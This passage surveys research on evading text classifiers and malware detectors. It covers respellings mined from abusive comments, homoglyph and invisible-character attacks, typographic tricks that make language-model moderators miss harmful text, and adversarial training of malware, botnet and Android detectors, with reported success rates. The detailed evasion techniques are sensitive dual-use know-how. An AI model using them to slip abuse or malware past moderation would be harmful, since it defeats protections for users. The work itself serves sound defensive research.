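Jigsaw rebuilt Perspective in 2022. The new model, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), reads text as bytes. It considers blocks of one to four bytes at each position and learns how much weight to give each block. BERT instead uses a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, which makes it sensitive to misspellings. On comments from Perspective's own traffic, the smaller version of the new model averaged 0.910 across twelve languages, compared with 0.840 for a version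 of BERT tailored to online comments, although BERT was slightly ahead in English. Lees and colleagues report that the new model also matched or beat the other models on deliberately obscured comments, but they describe the work against such edits as ongoing.

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious gaps in several categories of toxic language after that update. Its benchmark concentrates on meaning, so it is weak evidence about misspellings. Any better evidence must be collected by 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can repeat the 2017 test. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on Perspective as a measuring instrument.

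### Mining spellings from 18 million texts

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected spellings that people had already used, rather than inventing edits as Hosseini and colleagues did. Its method, ANTHRO, searched more than 18 million texts, many of them hateful, from nine sources including Reddit, Twitter, Wikipedia discussions and news comments.

ANTHRO looks for words that sound alike. It builds on Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. Le and colleagues changed it to treat look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character. They also let it keep more of the opening letters, so that fewer unrelated words share a code. If $S_k(w)$ is the code of word $w$ with the first $k+1$ characters kept, the collected variants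 of $w$ are

$$G_k^d(w) = \{\, w' : S_k(w') = S_k(w) \ \text{and} \ \mathrm{Lev}(w, w') \le d \,\},$$

where $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance. "Republikan" qualifies as a variant of "republican" because it has the same code and differs by one letter. The search produced more than 600,000 spellings.

Many of the obfuscations people write don't look like typing errors. People repeated letters, hyphenated words, substituted similar-sounding letters, and used capitals to bring out a second word, as in "democRATs". To see how closely machine-made edits resemble these, Le and colleagues generated every variant that four attacks could make from a list of offensive words and searched for them in real comments. The Reddit test used five words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had written it. The news test used more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments. VIPER, one of the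 four attacks, comes from *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) and replaces letters with visually similar ones, which in this test were mostly accented letters.

| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% of 244 | 7.1% of 152,000 |
| VIPER | 3.2% of 31 | 0.13% of 19,000 |
| DeepWordBug | 0% of 31 | 0.27% of 19,000 |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% of 323 | 55.7% of 29,000 |

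ANTHRO had an advantage because its own sources included Reddit and news comments. The percentages also understate how realistic TextBugger is. Its 7.1% amounts to about 11,000 spellings that people use, not far below ANTHRO's 16,000, but it also produced far more that nobody in the sample had written.

Words that sound alike don't always mean the same thing, so a collection like ANTHRO's can include words that merely resemble the target. Ye, Le and Lee (2025) had people check the human-written spellings in their dataset, *NoisyHate*. They report that these spellings differ in character from edits made by algorithms, and they offer the dataset for testing whether software can restore the intended word or understand the comment without restoring it.

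### What readers thought, and which words people hide

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with TextBugger on toxic comments where both attacks had fooled BERT. Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators with experience of toxic text saw the original with the two altered versions and chose which kept the meaning better. In a separate task, they chose which was more likely to have been written by a person. They preferred ANTHRO on both questions by a statistically significant margin. Some said they recognized its spellings from Reddit or YouTube, or had searched Reddit to see whether anyone wrote that way. They found "faiilure" more believable than "faioure", and "ign0rant" more believable than "ignorajt".

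This shows which attack readers preferred, but not how many ANTHRO comments they could understand, so it gives no valid success rate. Whether readers can understand the text matters for any generated abuse. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attacks on toxicity detectors often produce invalid or ambiguous examples. It introduced a pipeline in which models screen the examples and people verify their quality.

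Choosing the right word to alter may matter as much as how it is respelled. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments, using spellings they had collected. Perspective scored 0.95 on the original comments, 0.90 when random substitutions changed a quarter of each comment, and 0.82 when they changed half. The score fell to 0.12 under a combined attack that chose both the words and the spellings, using edits from TextBugger and ANTHRO. These figures are reported as precision, but every comment was toxic, so they are probably the share of comments that Perspective still detected. The tests may have used the model that Jigsaw was then replacing.

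Abusers rarely use a program to search for edits that evade a detector, but they know which words are insulting. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (2022) asked people which words in a post they would obscure, then applied twelve kinds of obfuscation to those words. Detectors were almost as vulnerable to these edits as to a white-box attack, and much more vulnerable to them than to untargeted edits from a dictionary. A test that places errors at random therefore overestimates robustness, even if people really use every misspelling in it.

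### Three filters and two classifiers

Le and colleagues also put three filters in front of BERT and RoBERTa. The first strips accents, the second converts look-alike characters into ordinary letters, and the third, NeuSpell, is a neural spelling corrector. The table gives raw success rates averaged over three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. In this test, DeepWordBug used look-alike characters.

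| Attack | BERT, no added filter | BERT, all three | RoBERTa, no added filter | RoBERTa, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | over 99% | 11% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |

VIPER appeared harmless against BERT but highly effective against RoBERTa, because this version of BERT strips accents by default and RoBERTa keeps them. Once RoBERTa had the same filter, the attack nearly always failed. An evaluator who tested only RoBERTa without the filter would have badly underestimated how much a few lines of code could protect it.

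Spelling correction did much less. NeuSpell cut TextBugger's success by an average of 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of human spelling, since correctors learn from common misspellings and artificial errors. But the difference comes entirely from RoBERTa, where NeuSpell cut TextBugger's success by about 18 points and ANTHRO's by 3. On BERT, which ignores capitals, it cut both by about 12 points. RoBERTa distinguishes capitals and ANTHRO uses them, so capitals probably account for much of ANTHRO's resistance.

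Putting everything in lower case would be an easy fix, but even in English it can delete the insult that the filter was meant to find. For example, it turns "democRATs" into the neutral word "democrats".

These tests were too easy for the classifiers in one respect: apart from changes in capitalization, they limited ANTHRO to variants at distance 1. This excluded "dirrrty", which is in the collection and which readers easily understand, because it is two letters longer than "dirty".

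### Training on what people wrote

A corrector built on artificial errors still let through about three-quarters of ANTHRO's attacks, averaged over both models. Le and colleagues therefore tried two defences. They trained BERT on real spellings from a separate set of 34 million news comments, so that the defender did not have the attacker's collection. They also trained a network that receives only the sound codes of the words.

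ANTHRO succeeded against undefended BERT on 71% to 82% of comments, depending on the dataset, against the retrained BERT on 30% to 41%, and against the sound-based network on only 2% to 15%. The sound-based network worked so well because ANTHRO picks variants with the same sound code as the original, so the network cannot tell them apart.

The combined attack could also use TextBugger's edits, many of which change how a word sounds. It succeeded on 86% of toxic comments and 92% of the cyberbullying texts against the sound-based network, and on 72% and 67% against the retrained BERT. An abuser can use either artificial errors or collected spellings, as long as readers can follow, but defences built for one did poorly when the other appeared.

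### Text that looks unchanged

Some edits change a classifier's input without changing what a reader sees. Classifiers receive text as numbers, and Unicode, the international standard, assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, built attacks from four kinds of hidden change. Homoglyphs replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. The other two use control characters. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a Unicode control that supports right-to-left languages can make the displayed order differ from the stored order, and a backspace character can hide its neighbour while leaving it in the file.

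A model's vocabulary seldom covers such sequences. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the attack against automatic fact-checkers and reported that the altered words become unknown tokens or the wrong word pieces. The attack often hit names and main verbs, the words most important for fact-checking. Boucher and colleagues found that one hidden change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models and that three could break most of them. They reported that the attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

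These attacks avoid the problem that undermined synonym substitution. The reader sees the original sentence, so its meaning cannot have changed, and the raw success rate should be close to the valid one. This holds only if the hidden characters arrive intact and display correctly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of filters for text-message spam, checked this for invisible characters and homoglyphs, the only two kinds of hidden attack it used. Both arrived intact over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

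Phishers had found this method on their own. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes how attackers put invisible characters inside malicious web addresses and got past Microsoft's checks on Office 365. The security company Avanan discovered the method in late 2018.

Visual attacks like VIPER are more noticeable, because readers can see the accents. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* found that they affected people mildly or not at all, while the performance of language-processing models dropped substantially. The effect on people depends on which substitute characters an attack picks. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) notes that spam often contains look-alike characters, but it also found that an earlier method of listing visually similar characters included some that people could hardly recognize. Attacks that use such a list need to be checked by human readers, as misspellings do.

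### What normalization removes, and from whom

Normalization converts different encodings of the same text into one form before classification. Unicode's standard forms do part of this, such as turning full-width letters into ordinary ones. They leave Cyrillic letters and many invisible characters unchanged because both have legitimate uses. A filter against evasion has to go further, and can use two lists published by the Unicode Consortium, one of characters intended to look the same and one of characters that people commonly confuse.

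Stripping accents, deleting invisible characters and converting look-alike letters usually does little harm to English text. In Spanish, stripping the accent from "año" (year) leaves "ano" (anus), so a filter that flags vulgar words could flag a New Year's greeting. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs invisible characters that set the reading direction. Converting Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters would ruin much ordinary Russian text.

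A more careful rule converts look-alikes only in words that mix two alphabets. It would catch an English insult with one Cyrillic letter, but not a word made entirely of look-alikes. The Russian word "сор" (litter), for example, looks exactly like the English "cop". Someone could type the Cyrillic letters to mean either word, and only the surrounding words show which. Le and colleagues ran their filters on English comments, so their results don't cover these problems.

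A model that reads bytes, as the 2022 version of Perspective does, needs no fixed vocabulary, but it still receives look-alike characters as different input. The Latin "a" takes one byte and the Cyrillic one takes two, so the model has to learn from examples that they can stand for the same letter.

### Language-model moderators and detectors of AI-written text

Some platforms now use large language models as moderators, which receive text as tokens rather than as an image of the page. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* tests attacks that place a harmful expression inside harmless text and use typography to make it stand out to human readers. It reports that these moderators can miss content that people readily recognize as harmful. A spelling corrector would not help if the words are spelled correctly. Normalization might even make detection harder by removing the visual cue and leaving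 only the harmless text.

Emoji cause a related problem, because they carry meaning that a model trained on words may not have learned. *Hatemoji* used 3,930 short statements to expose weaknesses in existing hate-speech detectors. The researchers then had people write examples meant to fool a working model, and trained new models on 5,912 of them. The new models did substantially better on hate expressed through emoji and remained strong on plain text.

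Detectors of AI-written text face a different adversary, someone who passes off machine-written work as their own. That person needs the text to read well, so visible misspellings work against them. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) classes misspellings as human-like and homoglyphs as non-human-like. It cites work in which GROVER, a model that both writes and detects fake news, often failed to tell machine-written articles from human ones after minor character changes. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) includes both kinds of change in its stress test of detectors. It draws its typing errors from a measured distribution of human typing errors and allows at most one edit per word.

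Human-like typing errors may be harder for a detector to handle than homoglyphs, because honest writers make them all the time, so it cannot treat them as a sign of tampering. Few people put Cyrillic letters into English words by accident, so a detector can remove homoglyphs or treat them as a sign of tampering. Invisible characters fall in between, because a writer can copy them from a web page without knowing it.

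### How long a collection stays useful

Le and colleagues point out that anyone can make a new readable spelling by repeating a letter. No list can include every such spelling, but a simple rule that shortens repeated letters would catch many of them. Invented words and private jokes are harder to anticipate.

The overlap test gives some idea of how incomplete a collection is. About 44% of ANTHRO's variants of offensive words did not appear in 34 million other news comments. Some may be different words that sound alike, and others may be spellings that one person used once. Either way, two large collections from similar places can differ a great deal. The BERT model retrained on one collection still failed on about a third of comments when the attack was built on another.

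That comparison is between sources, and Le and colleagues did not sort their spellings by when people wrote them, so it does not measure how quickly a collection goes out of date. This is a practical concern for *NoisyHate*, whose first version appeared in March 2023, more than two years before the published conference paper.

Collected spellings may also come from people who weren't trying to beat a filter. Most of the texts ANTHRO mined were not abusive, and many of their odd spellings are probably slips, jokes or emphasis. People who know a filter will delete their comment may write differently. A direct test would be to train a detector on one year's spellings and evaluate it on the next year's comments, from a site that had updated its filter in between.

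## Training detectors on attacks that could not be carried out

Developers can collect misspellings from public comments, but they usually have to make their own evasive malware, and keeping it working takes time. An attack on a feature vector can finish in a fraction of a second, while an attack on a real program may need to alter the file repeatedly and run the altered versions in a sandbox. Developers could skip this work if training on feature vectors that match no real file improved detectors as much as training on working malware.

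In PDF tests by Tong and colleagues, hardening on feature vectors protected one detector very well but left two others vulnerable to many rewritten files. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* compared training on unrealistic attacks with training on realistic ones for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware.

### The same comparison in three fields

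For each field, the researchers chose an attack they considered realistic and at least one they considered unrealistic. They used each attack to generate the same number of training examples. They then hardened copies of one model on the different sets and tested every copy against the realistic attack.

The text models were versions of DistilBERT, which is a smaller model than BERT. The realistic attack on them was TextFooler, which swaps words, and the unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which adds typing errors. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which kept related features consistent, unlike the unrealistic attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

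The Windows test used AIMED, a genetic search that changes the program file itself and runs each variant in a sandbox, looking for one that still works and evades the detector. The other two attacks, PGD and MoEvA2, needed less computation and altered only feature vectors. MoEvA2 is a genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues, which the researchers ran with and without rules on how the features relate.

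PGD took 0.002 seconds to generate each malware example, and AIMED took 45.3 seconds, over 22,000 times as long. At those speeds, generating the 1,500 training examples takes three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. For text and botnet traffic, the realistic attacks took only four to eight times as long as the unrealistic ones, so using unrealistic examples saves much less time there.

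The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack named in each row.

| Task and test attack | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
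| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

Training the botnet detectors on records generated by PGD protected them completely, even though none of those records obeyed the rules for traffic features. Training the text models on typing errors helped a little, and training the malware detector on vectors generated by PGD did almost nothing.

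Constraining the malware vectors did not help either. When MoEvA2 ran with the listed constraints, all of its examples satisfied them, but training on those examples gave a robust accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below the original detector's. MoEvA2 also took 36 seconds per example, so it would have saved little time even if it had worked.

Training on more unrealistic examples brought no improvement. When the researchers quadrupled the number for text and for malware, robust accuracy stayed below the level reached with realistic examples.

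The perfect botnet scores count only botnet records, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also score 100%. To check ordinary performance, the researchers measured how well each detector ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic, where guessing scores 50. After PGD training, this score was almost unchanged, at 97.3 for Neris and 63.5 for Rbot, whose detector was already poor before the training. But the score doesn't depend on the detector's alarm threshold, so false alarms could still have risen.

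### Direction and distance

To explain the results, the researchers compared how the attacks moved the same inputs. They used cosine similarity to compare directions, where 0 means a right angle, and defined a measure of distance that they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}.$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest input that the model correctly assigns to the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the attack moved the input as far as that neighbour.

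The malware attacks had little in common. The cosine similarity between AIMED's changes and those of each attack that took less compute averaged 0.39. AIMED's aggressiveness was 42.26 and PGD's was 0.02, so AIMED moved its files roughly two thousand times as far. PGD changed nearly every feature by a tiny amount, while AIMED made large changes to a few hundred, many of them related to the functions a program imports. Training a detector on PGD's small shifts therefore did not expose it to changes like AIMED's.

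The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers aimed PGD at a substitute neural network. This mismatch may also partly explain why PGD's examples failed, although MoEvA2, which needs no gradient, failed too.

For the botnets, PGD and FENCE changed the features in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, which the researchers examined feature by feature, both attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD also made small changes to every other feature it could, which made the records impossible, but training on them could still teach the detector not to rely too heavily on that one feature.

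This explanation fits the malware results well, but direction and distance do not explain why training on unrealizable examples helped the botnet detectors so much more than the text models. On film reviews, the two text attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.89 and aggressiveness scores of 0.90 and 0.84. On the Neris botnet data, the similarity was 0.88 and the scores were 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE. By these measures, the two text attacks were more alike than the two botnet attacks, yet the text model gained far less.

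The shared feature probably explains the botnet results better. For text, the researchers' explanation is coverage, meaning how widely an attack's examples spread across the model's internal representation. TextFooler's altered versions of positive film reviews were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug's typing errors probably left much of the decision boundary unchanged.

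These measures also have a practical drawback, because a developer has to make some realistic examples before comparing them with the unrealistic ones. Making a few dozen would take far less work than making thousands. But the researchers found these patterns after seeing the results and did not use them to predict the outcome for a new detector.

### Misspellings classed as unrealistic

The text results depend on a questionable choice of labels. The researchers classify DeepWordBug as unrealistic because typing errors break the constraints that Morris and colleagues proposed. They also ran the altered texts through LanguageTool, whose spelling correction filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's.

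People write readable misspellings to get past filters, while Hauser and colleagues found that most of TextFooler's word swaps did not clearly preserve the meaning. For someone posting abuse, a misspelling may therefore be a more realistic attack than a word swap. LanguageTool's result is a good reason to put a spelling corrector in front of a classifier, but it does not show that abusers would avoid misspellings.

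The text rows therefore support the narrower conclusion that training on misspellings does little to prepare a model for word swaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the same with Charmer's edits. Training on TextFooler raised robust accuracy against PWWS from 18.5% to 45.0% on offensive tweets, but both attacks swap words. The comparison did not test whether a model trained on word swaps resists misspellings.

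### PAD and the problem of rounding

The Android detector PAD was also trained on altered feature vectors, and it appeared to be very robust. It combines a neural network that detects malware with a second that detects signs of tampering, and its developers hardened both against a mixture of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) reports that, in earlier tests, PAD kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient-based attacks, even with no limit on the number of changed features, so the attacks succeeded less than 16.55% of the time.

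Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that such tests used weak attacks. PAD's features are zeros and ones, but a gradient attack usually produces fractions. If an attack moves a feature from 0 to 0.3, ordinary rounding turns it back to 0. The result is a vector of zeros and ones that may no longer evade the detector.

To fix this, they sort the features by how far the attack moved them, then switch them one at a time until the sample evades the detector. They tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack on an undefended network. The attack succeeded on at most 49.45% of samples with the older rounding methods and on 100% with theirs, so poor rounding alone had made the network appear robust on about half the samples.

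They also designed a new attack, σ-binary, which tries to change as few features as possible. A count of changed features has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with

$$\tilde{d} = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a switched one, so the sum is close to the true count and varies smoothly.

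The table gives raw success rates for this attack. The two detectors in the middle rows used adversarial training without a second network. The last column shows how often each detector flagged harmless apps when there was no attack.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
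| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

Adversarial training made small attacks harder but gave little protection once the attacker could change many features. At 50 changes, PAD did much worse than AT-MaxMA, a simpler defence.

The new attack accounts for only part of the gap between PAD's old and new results. A standard version of PGD succeeded against PAD 79.90% of the time when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran it for 10,000 steps and used their own rounding method. The earlier evaluation probably didn't make familiar attacks strong enough, though the two evaluations may differ in other ways. An attacker who didn't know about PAD's second network succeeded only 3.32% of the time.

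Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only feature vectors and report building no apps, though they assume that an attacker can approximately map the changes back to an app. Their results contradict the earlier claim, which also concerned gradient attacks, but don't give a valid success rate, because some of the vectors that beat PAD may match no working malware. DroidBreaker's results against DREBIN and Sec-SVM suggest that many of these vectors could be turned into working malware. However, both of those detectors are linear, and PAD may respond differently to the side effects of real edits.

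### When realizable examples help

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, found that training only on realizable examples, instead of impossible ones, does not always work either. They used a framework called Rubik to vary the parts of adversarial training separately on Android detectors. Realizable examples helped preserve accuracy on ordinary apps, but whether they also added robustness depended on the data, the features and the classifier.

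The type of classifier matters because a linear model has only one weight per feature, so adjusting the weights to catch a new attack may undo an adjustment made for an earlier one. A more flexible model can often fit both. Training also worked better when the feature set was compact and most features were used regularly, provided the model and the attack suited each other. The proportion of attacked samples in the training data affected how much accuracy on unattacked samples the detector lost in exchange for robustness.

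Bostani and colleagues also conclude that robustness depends mainly on whether training and the real attack change the same features. Rubik measures this overlap by counting how often each one alters a given feature. The Neris result fits this, because PGD's records were impossible but the feature they changed most was the one FENCE also exploited.

They found that adding more unrealistic examples can bring a real benefit. This contradicts the three-domain study, which concluded that unrealistic examples that do not help on a small scale never will. That study based its conclusion on a fourfold increase on two tasks, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

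They also advise evaluators to consider how robust a detector was before training. The Rbot and Neris detectors both ended at 100%, but Rbot had started at 84.9% and Neris at zero, so the Neris detector improved far more.

### Agents that learn which changes work

Several newer methods produce realizable examples with reinforcement learning. A program called an agent chooses from a list of changes that should leave the malware working, and it learns from the rewards it earns when an altered sample evades the detector. The detector then trains on the altered samples, and the agent attacks again.

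Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, applied this approach to a model from a well-known commercial antivirus product. The model reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Their method, AutoRobust, lets the agent add entries to a report or replace existing ones, for instance by changing a file name everywhere it appears. The agent is not allowed to remove entries, since that could require rewriting the malware.

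They edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, because making each change in a real program and running it again would have taken about seven years on their equipment. They argue that defenders have an advantage here, because an attacker needs a working program while a defender needs only the report it would produce. They checked the idea on a handful of real programs.

The agent could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes to a report, and the average report had about 1,000 entries. With these limits, it evaded the original malware detector 73.8% and 80.2% of the time. Training the detector on gradient-based examples barely helped, with evasion rates of 72.2% and 71.8%. After 15 rounds of AutoRobust, the evasion rates were 0% and 1.6%, and accuracy on unaltered reports was 99.1%, compared with 99.0% before.

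Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch against the finished detector, which is a much better test than reusing the agent from training. But the new agent had the same list of permitted changes, so the result does not cover an attacker who removes entries or finds a change that the list omits.

They also prove that a detector resists a given set of changes with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker using those changes succeeds with probability $1-p$. The proof is sound but hard to apply, because nobody knows whether a trained agent has found the best strategy. A low success rate may only mean that the agent stopped learning too early.

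Limited searches affect training as well as testing. When a realizable attack finds no way for a piece of malware to evade the detector, it produces no successful evasion to train on. This is harmless if no permitted change would work, but if the search missed one that would, the detector stays vulnerable to it and the developer doesn't know. AutoRobust reduces the problem slightly by also training on samples that were still detected after the attack had used up its permitted changes.

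In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) modified Windows programs with MAB-Malware, an attack that learns which file changes work best. In each round, they attacked the latest detector, then trained the next one on the examples from every round so far. This is meant to stop the detector from forgetting old attacks as it learns new ones.

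Jurečková and colleagues hardened a separate detector for each of three malware families. Standard detectors and detectors retrained only once missed up to 90% of the altered files, while repeated rounds of retraining cut this to between 0% and 1.89%. They call the result "near-total immunity", but they used MAB-Malware to generate both the training examples and the final test files. The PDF detectors trained on EvadeML had passed the same kind of test but then failed against other attacks.

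### A different attacker, then different changes

*REPLICANT* tested both kinds of generalization on Android. Its agent inserts code fragments from harmless apps, like the earlier transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues (which the paper calls APG), but it learns which fragments to choose and in what order. Seven types of detector were each trained for 15 rounds on one attack or the other, and then both attackers tried to evade the trained detectors with full knowledge of them. The table gives the attackers' average success rates.

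| Training examples | REPLICANT attacks | APG attacks |
|---|---|---|
| From REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| From APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples protected the detectors fairly well against an attack absent from their training data, but training on APG's examples did not, even though both attacks drew on the same fragments. APG's greedy search produced examples that evaded the detector in only a few ways. REPLICANT's examples came from throughout the agent's learning process, including its early experiments, and covered many more ways of evading the detector.

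One of the detectors trained on REPLICANT did much worse than average, and APG still succeeded against it 51.2% of the time. On ordinary apps, the training also lowered the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month of testing.

These examples are designed to be realizable. During the search, the agent used each fragment's recorded effect on the features, so it did not have to build a new app after every insertion. In tests by Scano and colleagues, such records missed many side effects, so the feature vectors of real attacks may differ somewhat from those used to train the detectors.

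Updating a hardened detector with recent apps can also make it more vulnerable to attack. When the researchers retrained theirs every month on 400 recent apps, it became much better at detecting new malware, but the success rate of a white-box attacker rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of attack training to each update reduced the rate to 0.6% with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The attackers never revised the strategies they had learned at the start, so an attacker who kept learning could probably succeed more often.

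In the hardest test, the researchers trained detectors against half of the available code fragments, then gave the attackers the rest in stages. With the original half, REPLICANT evaded the detectors trained on its own examples 8.7% of the time. With the full set, it evaded them 91.3% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the detectors trained on APG. The added fragments came from the same kind of source and worked in the same way as those used in training, so even a modest extension of the attacker's options undid most of the protection.
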